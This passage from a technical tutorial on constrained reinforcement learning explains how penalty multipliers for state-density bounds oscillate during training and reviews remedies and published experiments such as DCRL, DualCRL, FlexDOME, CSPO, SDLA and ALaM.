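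A large multiplier can make the actor's updates too large. BEE therefore divides the actor's loss by 1 plus the multiplier, which doesn't change the ratio between the weights on the reward and the penalty. At a multiplier of 99, the reward gets a weight of 1% and the penalty 99%.

### How fast each part should learn

De Cooman and Suykens advise updating the density model faster than the actor, so that the estimate describes the current policy. They also warn that a low penalty rate leads to many iterations with violations, while a high rate can make the penalties overshoot before the critic reflects them. They chose these rates for their grid-world task by experiment:

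| Model | Learning rate | Updated every | Average rate per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0.02 | step | 0.02 |
| Density | 0.004 | step | 0.004 |
| Actor | 0.004 | 2 steps | 0.002 |
| Penalties | 0.01 | 10 steps | 0.001 |

The order is a sensible starting point, but the numbers don't transfer directly to other tasks. In the two-route example with γ = 0.9, the short route exceeds the limit by 0.081 on the scale of d. With a rate of 0.01 and plain gradient steps, each update adds 0.00081 to the penalty, so it needs about 4,100 updates to reach 3.33. At one update every ten steps, the robot breaks the limit for about 41,000 of the 50,000 training steps. This calculation is worth doing before training, using guesses for the necessary penalty and the likely excess.

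The same rate also has a different effect in the two algorithms. DCRL measures the excess on the scale of ρ, which is 1/(1−γ) times as large as the scale DualCRL uses. A rate of 1 in DCRL therefore corresponds to a rate of 10 in DualCRL at γ = 0.9, and to 100 at γ = 0.99.

The target network limits how fast the penalties can usefully change. A penalty in U enters the critic's target for U immediately, but it affects the choice of route only through q′, the target network's value for U. In De Cooman and Suykens's settings, the target network moves 0.1% of the way towards the critic every two steps, so it takes 2,000 steps to cover 63% of a change in the critic. With the excess of 0.081, the 200 penalty updates in that time add about 0.16 to the penalty at a rate of 0.01, which is harmless. At a rate of 1, they add 16, almost five times the penalty the robot needs.

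### Diagnosing a failing run

The penalised return alone is not enough to find out what went wrong, so a useful log also contains the multipliers, the estimated density, a direct count of visits in fresh runs, the return without penalties, and the share of runs that reach the goal.

If a penalty keeps growing, the direct count is the first thing to check. A count within the limit means the density estimate is too high, perhaps because of smoothing across the edge of the hazard or old data in the buffer. A count above the limit can mean that the bound is infeasible or that the penalty isn't large enough yet. The ceiling on the multiplier from the duality argument, 33.3 in the two-route example, helps distinguish these two cases. If the long route is closed and α = 1, the penalty passes that ceiling after 42 rounds. Training an agent that only tries to avoid U then shows whether any policy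 can meet the limit.

Implementation errors can look the same. If visits increase as the penalty grows, the penalty probably has the wrong sign. If visits don't change, the penalty may not be reaching the critic, for example because the buffer contains old penalties or because episodes end when the agent enters the hazard. Holding the multiplier at a large fixed value, as in the earlier test for a wrong sign, shows whether the agent reacts to the penalty.

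If the agent keeps violating the constraint for a long time while the penalty is small and rising steadily, the penalty rate is usually too low. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price for violations. If it rises too slowly, the agent still gains more reward from a violation than the penalty takes away. If the penalty is close to 0 and barely moves, the cause may instead be a softplus output.

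When the penalty rate is too high, the penalty overshoots. The density drops far below the limit, the return without penalties falls, and the multiplier then falls slowly. In the two-route example, the multiplier falls nine times more slowly than it rose, because the excess is 0.81 and the unused allowance is 0.09. A lower penalty rate or a faster critic reduces the overshoot. But if the multiplier stays exactly constant while the density is 0, the state is probably missing from the batches, and a lower rate won't help.

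If the agent never reaches its goal, the first test is to train it with all penalties set to 0. If it still fails, the bounds are not the cause. If it succeeds, the penalty may have grown too large before the agent learned how much reward the goal gives. In a simulator, we can keep the penalty at 0 until the agent reaches the goal reliably and then start dual ascent. The limit itself may also rule out frequent success, as with the wet doorway.

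Another remedy is to cap the multiplier. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 and sets the cap at the largest value before the average return drops to 75% of the return with no penalty. This gave caps between 1 and 30 in five environments. The average multiplier peaked at only 25% to 46% of the cap.

The 75% rule fails if staying safe reduces the return by more than a quarter. In the two-route example, the long route's return is 62.5% of the short route's. A multiplier of 3 leaves the return at 8, and the next value in the test, 10, lowers it to 5. The rule therefore sets the cap at 3, which is below the necessary 3.33, so the robot takes the short route in every run. Before using a cap, a designer should check that a policy trained at that multiplier respects the limit.

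### Released code

Qin and colleagues released code for three of their tasks: routing electric vehicles, spraying pesticide from a drone and controlling a motor. The option `--constrained 0` turns the bounds off, so you can easily check whether the agent can solve the task without them. The instructions specify Python 3.6, which has had no updates since 2021, so running the code on a current system will probably take some work. The example weight file has "ddpg" in its name, so the vehicle task probably uses DDPG, which learns a deterministic policy.

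De Cooman and Suykens's code, `dualcrl`, uses the PyTorch library and covers their grid world and pendulum. It can combine density bounds with the method's other constraints and with entropy regularisation, which rewards random behaviour to encourage exploration. The Ecosyste.ms catalogue entry *Dual Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates the repository to April 2025 and its last recorded change to July 2025. The command `python main.py --mode train --job cliffwalk` trains the grid-world agent. `dualcrl` is the easier of the two projects to start from because its grid is small enough to compare the learned penalties and densities with an exact solution of the linear program.

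## Why training oscillates and how to steady it

In the two-route example, the best permitted policy takes the short route in one run out of ten, and the multiplier is 3.33. Dual ascent finds this multiplier but may never produce that policy. The table shows DCRL running with a step size of 1 and greedy policies.

| Rounds | Multiplier | Route | ρ(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 0, 0.81, 1.62, 2.43, 3.24 | short | 0.9 |
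| 6 to 13 | 4.05, falling by 0.09 a round to 3.42 | long | 0 |
| 14 | 3.33 | short | 0.9 |
| 15 to 23 | 4.14, falling by 0.09 a round to 3.42 | long | 0 |
| 24 | 3.33 | short | 0.9 |

From round 14 on, the robot takes the short route once every ten rounds. Over ten rounds, ρ(U) averages exactly 0.09, the limit, and the return averages exactly 5.3, the best permitted return. No single policy in the run has either value.

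A smaller step size steadies the multiplier but not the policy. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier ends up between 3.33 and 3.41, but the robot still takes the short route in one round out of ten.

Algorithms that change the policy gradually can also oscillate. Suppose each update slightly raises p, the probability of the short route, when the multiplier is below 3.33 and slightly lowers it when the multiplier is above 3.33. When the rising multiplier reaches 3.33, p peaks, but the multiplier keeps rising until p has fallen to 0.1. The multiplier is then still above 3.33, so p falls below 0.1. The same delay makes p overshoot 0.1 on the way back up.

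### The last policy and the average policy

If training stops at an arbitrary late round, there is a 10% chance that the last policy is the one that always takes the short route. If a company copies that policy to 1,000 robots, all of them cross the hazard in every run. Deploying the saved policy with the highest return is worse, because that policy is always the unsafe one.

Many convergence guarantees cover only the average over training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, prove that after T updates the average shortfall in return and the average violation are both at most a constant times 1/√T. They replace negative values with 0 only after averaging the violation, so a safe round can cancel an unsafe one.

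In the two-route run, the step size is 1, so each update adds that round's excess density to the multiplier, and the total excess after T rounds equals the multiplier. The multiplier never exceeds 4.14, so the average excess is at most 4.14/T, which shrinks toward zero as training continues. The average density falls from 0.126 after 100 rounds to 0.094 after 1,000.

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses a stricter measure called strong violation, which adds up the violations without subtracting anything for safe rounds. In the two-route run, strong violation grows by 0.81 every ten rounds for as long as training lasts. This measure is better when harm is irreversible, because a robot cannot undo an accident by being cautious later.

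### What DCRL's convergence theorem covers

Qin and colleagues prove a convergence result, their Theorem 2, for training in which each round finds only a nearly optimal policy. Let f be the negative of the return, written as a function of the density. The theorem assumes that f is strongly convex with modulus κ > 0, which means that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. It also assumes that each round's policy comes within ε of the best possible penalised objective. The supporting lemma requires a step size α of at most κ. Training then converges to multipliers σ̂ that satisfy

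distance from σ̂ to the nearest optimal multipliers ≤ C₁ √(ε/κ),

gap between the dual value at σ̂ and the optimal dual value ≤ C₂ ε/κ².

Reducing the policy error ε to a quarter of its value therefore halves the first bound and quarters the second. The constants C₁ and C₂ depend on another constant from a 1993 theorem, which proves that the constant exists but doesn't give its value. A designer therefore can't use these bounds to calculate the error in advance.

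The strong convexity assumption fails for the problem as stated. The return is a weighted sum of the densities, so f is linear and κ is 0. Both bounds then divide by zero, and no positive step size is small enough.

The two-route run shows that this matters. The robot picks the best policy for the current penalty in every round, so ε is 0, but training never converges. In round 24, both quantities in the theorem are close to their optimal values, with the multiplier off by less than 0.004 and the dual value at 5.303 instead of 5.3. The density in that round is still ten times the limit.

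Qin and colleagues suggest adding a strongly convex regularisation term when f is not strongly convex. Suppose we subtract (κ/2)ρ(U)² from the return, with κ = 1 and a step size of 1. The multiplier then goes through 0, 0.81, 1.62, 2.43 and 3.24 and settles at 3.243 in the sixth round. The density there is exactly 0.09, so the last policy is now the one we want.

This regulariser has three costs:

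- It changes the problem. With κ = 5 and no limit on U, the best regularised policy has a return of 7.22 instead of 8.
- A small κ distorts less but requires small steps. With κ and the step size both at 0.01, the robot takes the short route for about 410 rounds before the penalty is high enough.
- The penalty per visit now depends on how often the policy visits U, so it is no longer a fixed change to the reward. DCRL's printed algorithm passes a fixed modified reward to a standard learning method and contains no such term. The theorem therefore applies to a modified algorithm.

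The paper's abstract describes the constraints as "guaranteed to be satisfied", but according to its conclusion, the algorithm gives no such guarantee during training, which fits the early violations already mentioned. The two statements are compatible if the abstract means the policy that DCRL returns, because the stopping rule accepts only a policy within every bound. The guarantee then depends on the density estimate being correct and on the loop stopping, which it never does in the two-route example.

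### Entropy regularisation

Entropy measures how random a policy's choices are. Adding a small reward for entropy makes the policy change smoothly as the penalty rises. With a weight ω on the entropy, the best policy in the two-route example takes the short route with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3 − 0.9σ)/ω)),

where 3 − 0.9σ is the advantage of the short route after the penalty.

With ω = 0.1 and a step size of 1, the multiplier overshoots once to 3.78 and then settles at about 3.58. By round 11, p is 0.098. The multiplier is higher than 3.33 because it must also offset the reward for random behaviour, but the resulting policy is almost exactly the best permitted one.

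The weight ω must suit the step size. At a step size of 1, the oscillation returns if ω is below about 0.036. A large weight lowers the return when no limit applies. With ω = 1 and no limit on U, the robot takes the worse, longer route in 5% of runs, and its return falls from 8 to 7.86.

Entropy also doesn't work with a limit of exactly 0. The formula gives the short route a positive probability at every finite penalty, so the multiplier never stops growing. If the designer has deleted the unsafe states from the model, as described earlier, entropy still works for the remaining choices.

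### Averaging the policies

Since the average over the rounds has the right density, we can try to deploy that average. One way is to save the policies and draw one at random at the start of each run. In the two-route example, drawing from rounds 14 to 23 gives exactly the best permitted policy. Including the early rounds spoils the result, because the average density over rounds 1 to 23 is 0.235.

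In a longer task, choosing a policy at random at the start can concentrate the time spent in the hazard in a few runs. This method also requires storing every policy.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* instead averages the visit frequencies of the past policies and derives from them a single policy that makes a new random choice at every step. It proves that this policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The policy respects the limits because every policy executed in training does. Keeping those training policies within the limits requires a known policy that satisfies all the limits with room to spare.

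Simply averaging the policies' action probabilities can produce an unsafe policy. Suppose policy A always goes through a doorway and turns right, while policy B goes through it in 10% of runs and then turns left onto a wet patch. If we pick one policy at random for each run, 5% of runs reach the patch. If we average their action probabilities in each state, 55% of runs go through the doorway and half of those turn left, so 27.5% reach the patch.

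The correct average gives each policy's action probabilities a weight proportional to how often that policy visits the state. At the doorway, the weights are 1 for A and 0.1 for B, so the robot should turn left with probability 0.1/1.1 ≈ 9%. That again sends 5% of all runs onto the patch.

The algorithm in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* calculates these weights from the true transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. A practical substitute is to record the same number of runs from each saved policy, weight the step at time t by γᵗ, and train a new policy to imitate the pooled actions. States that the saved policies visit often then automatically count for more. The result depends on how well the new policy imitates the rare actions near the hazard, so that policy needs its own safety test.

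### A shrinking safety margin

A safety margin makes the training limit stricter than the real one. On its own, it doesn't stop the oscillation. If we train the greedy robot with a limit of 0.045 instead of 0.09, it takes the short route in one round in twenty instead of one in ten, but in that round its density is still 0.9.

Zuo and colleagues therefore combine a margin with regularisation in an algorithm called FlexDOME. It rewards entropy and also shrinks the multiplier slightly at every update, which damps the swings. With a weight ω on both terms, a margin m and a limit b, the update in the two-route example is

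σ ← max(0, (1 − αω)σ + α(ρ(U) − b + m)).

Once training settles, the density is b − m + ωσ. With ω = 0.01 and no margin, it settles at about 0.124, because the shrinking term cancels part of the penalty. A margin of 0.034 brings it back to 0.09, so the margin compensates for the error that regularisation introduces as well as for errors in the learned model.

The paper proves two guarantees for problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps per episode. With constant settings chosen for a small error ε, the current policy eventually comes within a multiple of ε of the best return and has no violation. This applies to the last iterate, which most people deploy. The number of updates needed grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many updates.

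The second guarantee applies when the margin and regularisation shrink during training. The strong violation over T episodes then stays nearly constant, whereas it grows as T^(6/7) under the best earlier method with a last-iterate guarantee. In exchange, the total loss of return grows as T^(5/6), compared with √T for methods that guarantee only the average. For a million episodes, these terms are 100,000 and 1,000, ignoring constants.

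The theoretical schedule is very slow for density bounds. The margin shrinks roughly as t^(−1/6), so after a million episodes it is still a tenth of its initial size. The margin must also be smaller than the limit, since no policy can visit U less than zero times. If the margin starts at 1 and the limit is 0.001, it takes about 10¹⁸ episodes to fall below the limit. Until then, the training problem is infeasible. The "constant" in the proof includes the worst possible violation for each of those episodes.

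Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME on randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, multiplying the theoretical margin by 0.00001 to avoid excessive caution. When the agent also had to estimate a noisy safety threshold, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while plain primal-dual training and an earlier regularised method oscillated. With a fixed threshold, FlexDOME lost slightly more return than the earlier method. Severe oscillations came back when they removed the regularisation. The results support combining regularisation with a small margin, but the experiments didn't test the margin that the theorem requires.

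### Reacting to the current violation

A multiplier is slow because it adds up past violations. An augmented Lagrangian adds a second penalty for the current one. The effective penalty per visit becomes

max(0, σ + c × (ρ(U) − b)),

where c is a positive constant. After the policy update, this value becomes the new multiplier.

In the two-route example with c = 5, the effective penalty reaches 3.33 when p is 0.84, so the first policy takes the short route in 84% of runs. The multiplier is then 3.33, and the second policy takes that route in exactly 10% of runs, so training finishes in two rounds. The extra term doesn't change the optimum because it is 0 once the density equals the limit.

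This works only if the policy update recalculates the penalty as p changes. A standard method given a fixed penalty at the start of the round will again choose one route or the other. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust the action probabilities in small steps, are therefore the natural choice.

*CSPO* (Constraint-Sensitive Policy Optimization; Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) makes the extra penalty for a given violation larger when the cost is less sensitive to the policy's parameters. Let g be the amount by which the cost exceeds its limit and ∇g its gradient with respect to those parameters. If g were linear, the shortest parameter change that restores safety would have length g/‖∇g‖. While the cost exceeds its limit, CSPO adds a·g/‖∇g‖² to the multiplier, where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the violation to correct.

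This works perfectly in the two-route example if p itself is the parameter. At p = 1, the excess is 0.81 and the gradient is 0.9, so the shortest step is 0.9 and leads to p = 0.1. But a neural network usually outputs a score x, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). At x = 4, p is 0.98 and barely changes with x, so the formula gives a step of 50, although 6.2 would be enough. CSPO limits and smooths the scaling factor, and it ends a round of updates early if the policy has changed too much. Implementations should keep these safeguards.

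Belouadah and colleagues tested CSPO on nine simulated robot tasks with five random seeds. In a task where a point robot must reach a goal, CSPO's return was 23.8, compared with 21.8 for PPO-Lag, a standard primal-dual method. In the Hopper task, CSPO's return was 1,692 and PPO-Lag's was 607. Both methods stayed within the cost limit in these two tasks. In HalfCheetah, however, another method reached a return of 2,871 within the limit, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

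The CSPO paper uses a = 0.85 for walking and running tasks and a = 0.3 for navigation, so the method still needs some tuning. The paper also warns that the gradient can be noisy when costs are sparse or discontinuous. An indicator cost for a rarely visited region is both, so CSPO may perform worse on a strict density bound than on these benchmarks.

### When a network holds the multipliers

A network that holds the multipliers can penalise safe states near a hazard. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* explains that using such a network also makes the oscillation worse, because a multiplier's overshoot in one state spreads to neighbouring states. The agent then retreats from the whole area, so its new data no longer include the hazard. Training on those data can make the network forget the penalty at the hazard, and the agent may return.

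The paper's method, ALaM, uses the augmented Lagrangian. For each state, it calculates a target from the old multiplier and the current violation, then fits the network to these targets by least-squares regression.

The target has to stay fixed during the fit. If the program recalculates it from the current network at every step, the update is ordinary dual ascent with a different step size wherever the target is positive, because the gradient there is 2c times the violation times the gradient of the network's output. The paper's printed loss for its practical algorithm has the current network's output in the target, so an implementer could easily make this mistake.

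In eight simulated tasks, ALaM's training curves were steadier than those of a multiplier network trained by dual ascent. Removing the regression from ALaM also made training oscillate more. The convergence proof assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, which is generally false when the policy is expressed as action probabilities. With finitely many states and density bounds, we can avoid this problem by optimising the densities themselves, because the return and the bounds are linear in the densities.

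ALaM's limits apply to each state, but they are not density bounds. They restrict the expected future violations from a given starting state, whereas a density bound restricts how often the agent arrives in a state. Suppose a robot starts beside the patch in 1% of runs and always drives onto it from there. It breaks ALaM's limit at that starting point, although these runs add very little to the density of the patch. To use the method for density bounds, we could replace the future violations in the target with d̂(s) − b(s), which gives

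target = max(0, σ₊(s) + c(d̂(s) − b(s))).

### Structural dual adaptation

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives another explanation for the instability. Suppose a fixed policy has average cost C̄ and the budget is D. The multiplier that minimises the Lagrangian is 0 if C̄ is below D and the largest allowed value if C̄ is above D. An entropy reward doesn't remove this jump, because the entropy of a fixed policy doesn't depend on the multiplier. This argument applies to methods that solve for the multiplier exactly. Dual ascent changes the multiplier in small steps, so entropy can still steady it, as in the two-route example.

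Their method, SDLA, replaces the jump with a continuous response:

λ = β(C̄ + M(λ) − D), kept between 0 and a maximum value.

β sets how strongly the penalty responds, and M(λ) is a second average of the cost that gives more weight to runs with a high penalised return. The policy is likely to move towards these runs next, so the penalty can rise before the average cost exceeds the budget. If all runs have the same cost, the penalty becomes positive once that cost exceeds half the budget. With a budget of 25 and β = 0.1, the penalty is 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at a cost of 25. A simple search over λ solves the equation, so there is no step size to choose.

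The share of training updates over the budget fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lag to 6.7% with SDLA in the Ant task, and from 41.7% to 13.0% in Walker2d. SDLA's multiplier changed about ten times more per update than PPO-Lag's, so the improvement came from a faster response, not a steadier multiplier. SDLA doesn't eliminate violations, and 27.1% of updates in the Swimmer task were still over the budget.

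SDLA's main weakness is that its penalty depends only on the latest runs, so it can settle at a cost above or below the limit. Dual ascent, by contrast, keeps raising the penalty until the policy meets the limit. Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the exact optimum if β has one particular value, but calculating that value requires the optimal multiplier.

In the two-route example, the correct β is 37. At β = 20, the policy would have to visit U with a density of about 0.128 to sustain the necessary penalty. At the default β of 0.1, the penalty cannot exceed 0.17, so the robot always takes the short route. The default suits benchmarks with costs in the tens or hundreds, so a designer who applies SDLA to a density bound has to choose a new β.

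### From one cost budget to many density bounds

The experiments with these remedies leave separate density bounds untested:

| Method | Limits in the experiments |
|---|---|
| FlexDOME | One constraint in small random problems |
| CSPO | One cost budget of 25 in each task |
| SDLA | One cost budget in each task |
| ALaM | A limit on future violations from each state |

When the limit applies to total visits to a region, a single budget is enough. The remedies for oscillation then need new constants and more data on rare visits, but they don't need to be redesigned.

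Bounding 100 cells separately is harder. FlexDOME's theory allows several constraints, but some policy must satisfy all 100 bounds with room for a margin. Belouadah and colleagues give a formula for several constraints but leave the extension to future work. The formula needs a separate gradient for each bound, so each round would require 100 gradients instead of one. SDLA finds one multiplier by searching along a line, so 100 multipliers would need a different solver.

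For a bound on a region's total, a reasonable first choice is an actor-critic method with a small entropy reward and an extra penalty for the current violation. In the two-route example, either addition alone produces a good last policy, and neither requires a known safe policy. For many separate bounds, ALaM's regression with the density target above is the closest fit because it already handles a different multiplier in every state.

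## Experiments with a marked unsafe region

An experiment with a marked unsafe region has to measure both how much time the agent spends in the region and how often it reaches its goal, because an agent that starts outside the region can avoid it by never moving. The cleanest published tests use known equations of motion, so errors in learning cannot affect the result.

### Navigation with known dynamics

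Chen and Ames first tested their method on a simulated point robot in a plane. The robot chooses its velocity directly, in any direction, up to a speed of 0.5. Its destination is a disc of radius 0.1, and it receives a penalty of 1 per unit of time until it arrives, so it takes the fastest route unless there is a limit on how often it can visit states. That limit keeps it out of a marked danger area.

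The algorithm stopped after 4 iterations. The density in the danger area was then zero, and the value function had only a small "bump" around it.

A small added penalty can be enough to keep robots out of the danger area. Suppose the area is a disc of diameter D and a robot moves at a speed of 0.5. Driving through the centre takes 2D units of time, while following the edge to the opposite side takes about 3.14D, which is 1.14D longer. If every unit of time already carries a penalty of 1, an extra penalty of 0.57 per unit of time inside the disc makes the two routes equally good. Shorter cuts through the disc can be deterred with an even smaller penalty, so an extra penalty just above 0.57 keeps every robot out.

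The formulation also covers whether the robots reach their destination. Robots enter the plane at a steady rate and leave it only at the destination. If some of them got stuck, they would pile up and the density would never settle. Chen and Ames also assume that the robot can reach the destination from every relevant state. A solution with a steady density and no visits to the danger area therefore means that the robots arrive safely, up to the accuracy of the numerical solver.

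In a second test, a disturbance pushes the robot in any direction at a speed of up to 0.25, half the control limit. In each iteration, the algorithm now also finds the disturbance that keeps the robot in the danger area longest under the current controller, and computes the density under that disturbance. If even this density is zero in that area, no disturbance within the limit can push the robot into it. Chen and Ames found a controller that passes this test.

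The robot has enough control to do this because, at the edge of the danger area, it can use half of its control to cancel a push towards the hazard and still move along the edge at √(0.5² − 0.25²) ≈ 0.43, or 87% of its top speed. The guarantee doesn't cover stronger disturbances. The controller is also optimal only for the worst disturbance, so it may be needlessly slow in calm conditions.

The third test used a real Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that balances by moving its wheels. Its state consists of its position, speed, pitch angle and rate of pitch change, and its only control is the torque on the wheels. Its existing controller drives it to a point 1.8 metres along the track, which would make a pole attached to one side hit a round obstacle. The location of the pole's tip depends on both the Segway's position and its pitch, so the unsafe region is a set of combinations of the two.

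The cost in this problem is the squared difference between the new controller's torque and the existing controller's. The algorithm therefore looks for the smallest change that keeps the pole clear of the obstacle. It took 223 iterations. The resulting controller speeds up before the obstacle, which tilts the tip of the pole down and out of the way.

The point robot can change direction immediately, but the Segway must start to tilt well before it reaches the obstacle. The penalty therefore has to change decisions made much earlier, which is probably one reason the Segway needs more iterations. Each iteration also takes more computation, because with 50 grid points per variable, the point robot's problem has 2,500 points and the Segway's has 6.25 million.

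On the real Segway, the tip of the pole avoided the obstacle in the run that Chen and Ames present. They don't report how many runs they made, how far the pole stayed from the obstacle, or how close the Segway stopped to its destination. The cost function doesn't include the destination and only rewards similarity to a controller that goes there, so the Segway arrives only if the new controller returns to the old behaviour after the obstacle. The run shows that a controller computed this way can work on hardware, but we can learn little from one success about how often it would fail.

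### The Mars rover and a predictable tie

Qin and colleagues tested DCRL on a simulated Mars rover without giving the algorithm the equations of motion. The rover starts at a random place in area 1 and has to reach area 3. It loses reward in proportion to the energy it uses and gains 10 points on arrival. The constraint is an upper limit on the time it spends in area 2, which is dangerous.

The experiments compared DCRL with two other methods. One was DDPG without any constraint, which was trained only to save energy. The other was RCPO (Reward Constrained Policy Optimization), which Tessler and colleagues published in 2019. RCPO subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the rover is in area 2 and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. DCRL and RCPO both met the limit and used similar amounts of energy.

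Theory predicts this tie, because a limit on the total time in one region is an ordinary cost limit. Both methods therefore solve the same problem, with the same best policy and the same best penalty. Any remaining difference comes from the step size, the estimate of the visits or the method used to improve the policy.

The prediction assumes that DCRL limits the total density in area 2. Separate limits on parts of the area could force the rover to vary its route or avoid the area more often. Qin and colleagues say only that they converted the time limit into an equivalent density constraint. The similar energy use suggests that the two constraints were about equally strict. The random starting points may also have spread the crossings over the area, so that separate limits made little difference.

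DCRL's density estimate was good enough for DCRL to match a method that measures the cost directly. The tie gives no reason to prefer DCRL for a single hazard.

Qin and colleagues discuss the rover's energy use and its time in area 2, but not the share of runs that reached area 3, so it is less clear whether the rover arrived. A parked rover would score well on both measures. The rovers probably did arrive, because the 10 points for arrival make the trip better than parking if it uses less than 10 points' worth of energy.

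### Unstable squares beside a cliff

De Cooman and Suykens tested DualCRL on CliffWalking, a standard grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent has to get from the lower left corner to the lower right corner, and the squares between them form a cliff. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* page, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a step into the cliff, and the episode ends at the goal. The shortest route runs along the row next to the cliff and takes 13 steps.

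De Cooman and Suykens declared two squares near the cliff unstable and limited the density of each to a small number ε. They also added two ridges where horizontal movement is difficult. For the ridges they used a transition constraint of the form

p(s,a) c̄(s,a) ≤ 0,

where p(s,a) is the discounted share of time in which the agent is in s and takes action a, and c̄(s,a) is the expected cost of that move. If the cost is positive, only p(s,a) = 0 satisfies the constraint. The constraint therefore bans horizontal moves on the ridges and leaves vertical moves free.

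After 20,000 training steps, the policy went around both the unstable squares and the ridges, as the constraints were meant to ensure. De Cooman and Suykens plot the policy and its estimated density, but do not report a return, an arrival rate or a count of visits to the unstable squares.

The plot is harder to interpret without the value of ε, which De Cooman and Suykens describe only as small and strictly positive and don't list in their table of settings. If the direct route takes the agent through an unstable square once, at step 5, then following it in every run gives that square a density of 0.01 × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.0095 with their discount factor of 0.99. A limit of ε = 0.01 would therefore allow the agent to take the direct route every time.

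How often the agent could take the direct route also depends on the scale of the density estimate. A run of 13 to 15 steps contains about 13% of the total discounted weight, and the rest falls after the goal. If the program instead estimates a square's density as its share of the recorded steps, one visit per run counts as about 0.07. The table shows the result under each reading, if the safe route takes 15 steps.

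| ε | Discounted density | Share of recorded steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.1% of runs | 0.15% of runs |
| 0.001 | 11% of runs | 1.5% of runs |
| 0.01 | every run | 15% of runs |

Anyone reproducing the experiment should therefore check both ε and the counting rule in the `cliffwalk` job file. According to the README on Ecosyste.ms, each environment has a job file that defines its constraints.

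The experiment also doesn't test the density bound alone. If both unstable squares lie in the row next to the cliff, the agent can avoid them by moving up one more row, which takes 2 extra steps. A ridge across the direct route could force the same detour even without a limit on visits to those squares. Training with neither constraint, each one alone, and both would separate the two effects.

A run without the ridges would also allow a precise check of the learned penalties. At a discount factor of 0.99, the 2 extra steps reduce the return by about 1.75 points. If ε is small enough to restrict the direct route, the penalties along that route, discounted back to the start, should add up to the same amount. In the exact solution, the whole penalty falls on the first unstable square. The second square's multiplier is 0 because discounting gives it a slightly lower density, so its limit isn't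 binding. If training gives very different penalties, the density estimate or the penalty update probably has an error.

De Cooman and Suykens plot the policy after 20,000 steps and the value function after 50,000. They used the value-based version of DualCRL, whose greedy policy can switch between a safe and an unsafe route as the penalty changes. The plots show the policy at only one point in training, so they also cannot rule out such switching.

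The policy might also stay safe by accident. The replay buffer in this experiment holds 10,000 steps. Once the last visits to an unstable square have left the buffer, the sampled update can no longer lower the penalty, even if the penalty is higher than needed to meet the limit. This helps safety, but it isn't evidence that training found the right penalty.

A second CliffWalking experiment limits actions instead of visits. It starts from a teacher policy that keeps as far from the cliff as possible. An entropy term pulls the agent towards the teacher, but a constraint requires the agent to move down with a probability above 0.5 in every square of the top row except the first and last. Under this constraint, the agent would follow the teacher across all ten middle squares in fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs.

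De Cooman and Suykens gradually reduced the teacher's influence. The agent copied the teacher at first, then left the top row, and after 50,000 steps it used a more efficient path closer to the cliff. The experiment shows that such constraints can push an agent away from cautious behavior, but it set no bound on visits to the cliff, and only the reward of −100 kept the agent off it.

### A pendulum that should swing up on the left

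In the second DualCRL environment, which has continuous states and actions, the agent applies torque to a pendulum to try to swing it up and balance it. The reward is highest when the pendulum stands upright, with smaller deductions for speed and torque. De Cooman and Suykens marked the upper right quadrant as the region to avoid and required d(s) ≤ ε at every state in it. They also limited the expected squared angular velocity over the whole run.

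They trained 10 models with these constraints for 50,000 steps each, then ran each model for 4 episodes of 200 steps, recording 8,000 states in total. They plotted the density of these states next to the density for a baseline trained with entropy regularisation but without the constraints.

The constrained policies swung up on the left and avoided the highest speeds. They used the lower right quadrant to gain momentum, which the constraints allow. The plot also shows that the pendulum balanced around the upright position. De Cooman and Suykens don't report how many episodes ended that way or how much the constraints reduced the return.

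The velocity limit makes it difficult to say how much of the change came from the density bound, because a slower pendulum takes a different path to the top and spends different amounts of time along the way. But the velocity limit cannot explain the preference for the left, since the task is symmetrical and the limit applies equally in both directions. One model might prefer the left by chance, but if each model chose a side at random, all ten would choose the left only once in 1,024 times. The density bound is therefore the likely cause, provided most of the models did swing up on the left. The plot combines all ten, so separate results for each model would make this argument much stronger.

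Some visits to the upper right quadrant remained. De Cooman and Suykens attribute them to random starts, which can put the pendulum there before the agent acts. This must be part of the explanation, because the standard environment draws the starting angle evenly from the whole circle, so about 10 of the 40 episodes should start in the quadrant. If the pendulum takes 10 steps to leave, those starts account for about 100 of the 8,000 recorded states, or 1.25%.

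Balancing could produce many more visits. The upright position lies exactly on the border of the quadrant, so a pendulum that leans slightly to the right is inside the forbidden region. If it reaches the top after 60 steps and then rests a fraction of a degree to the right, it spends 70% of the episode there. De Cooman and Suykens mention that the policies stabilise the pendulum partly in this quadrant. The remaining visits therefore don't all come from random starts, and the plot doesn't separate the two sources.

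The border also causes a problem during training, because the Gaussian kernel smooths visits across it. When the pendulum is balanced exactly upright, half of each kernel's weight falls inside the quadrant, so the penalty can rise next to the position that earns the most reward.

A better test would leave a gap between the upright goal position and the forbidden region. If the region began 15 degrees to the right of upright, small corrections at the top would no longer count as violations, but a swing up on the right would still have to pass through the region. Starting every evaluation episode with the pendulum hanging down would also help, because any visit to the region would then result from the agent's own actions.

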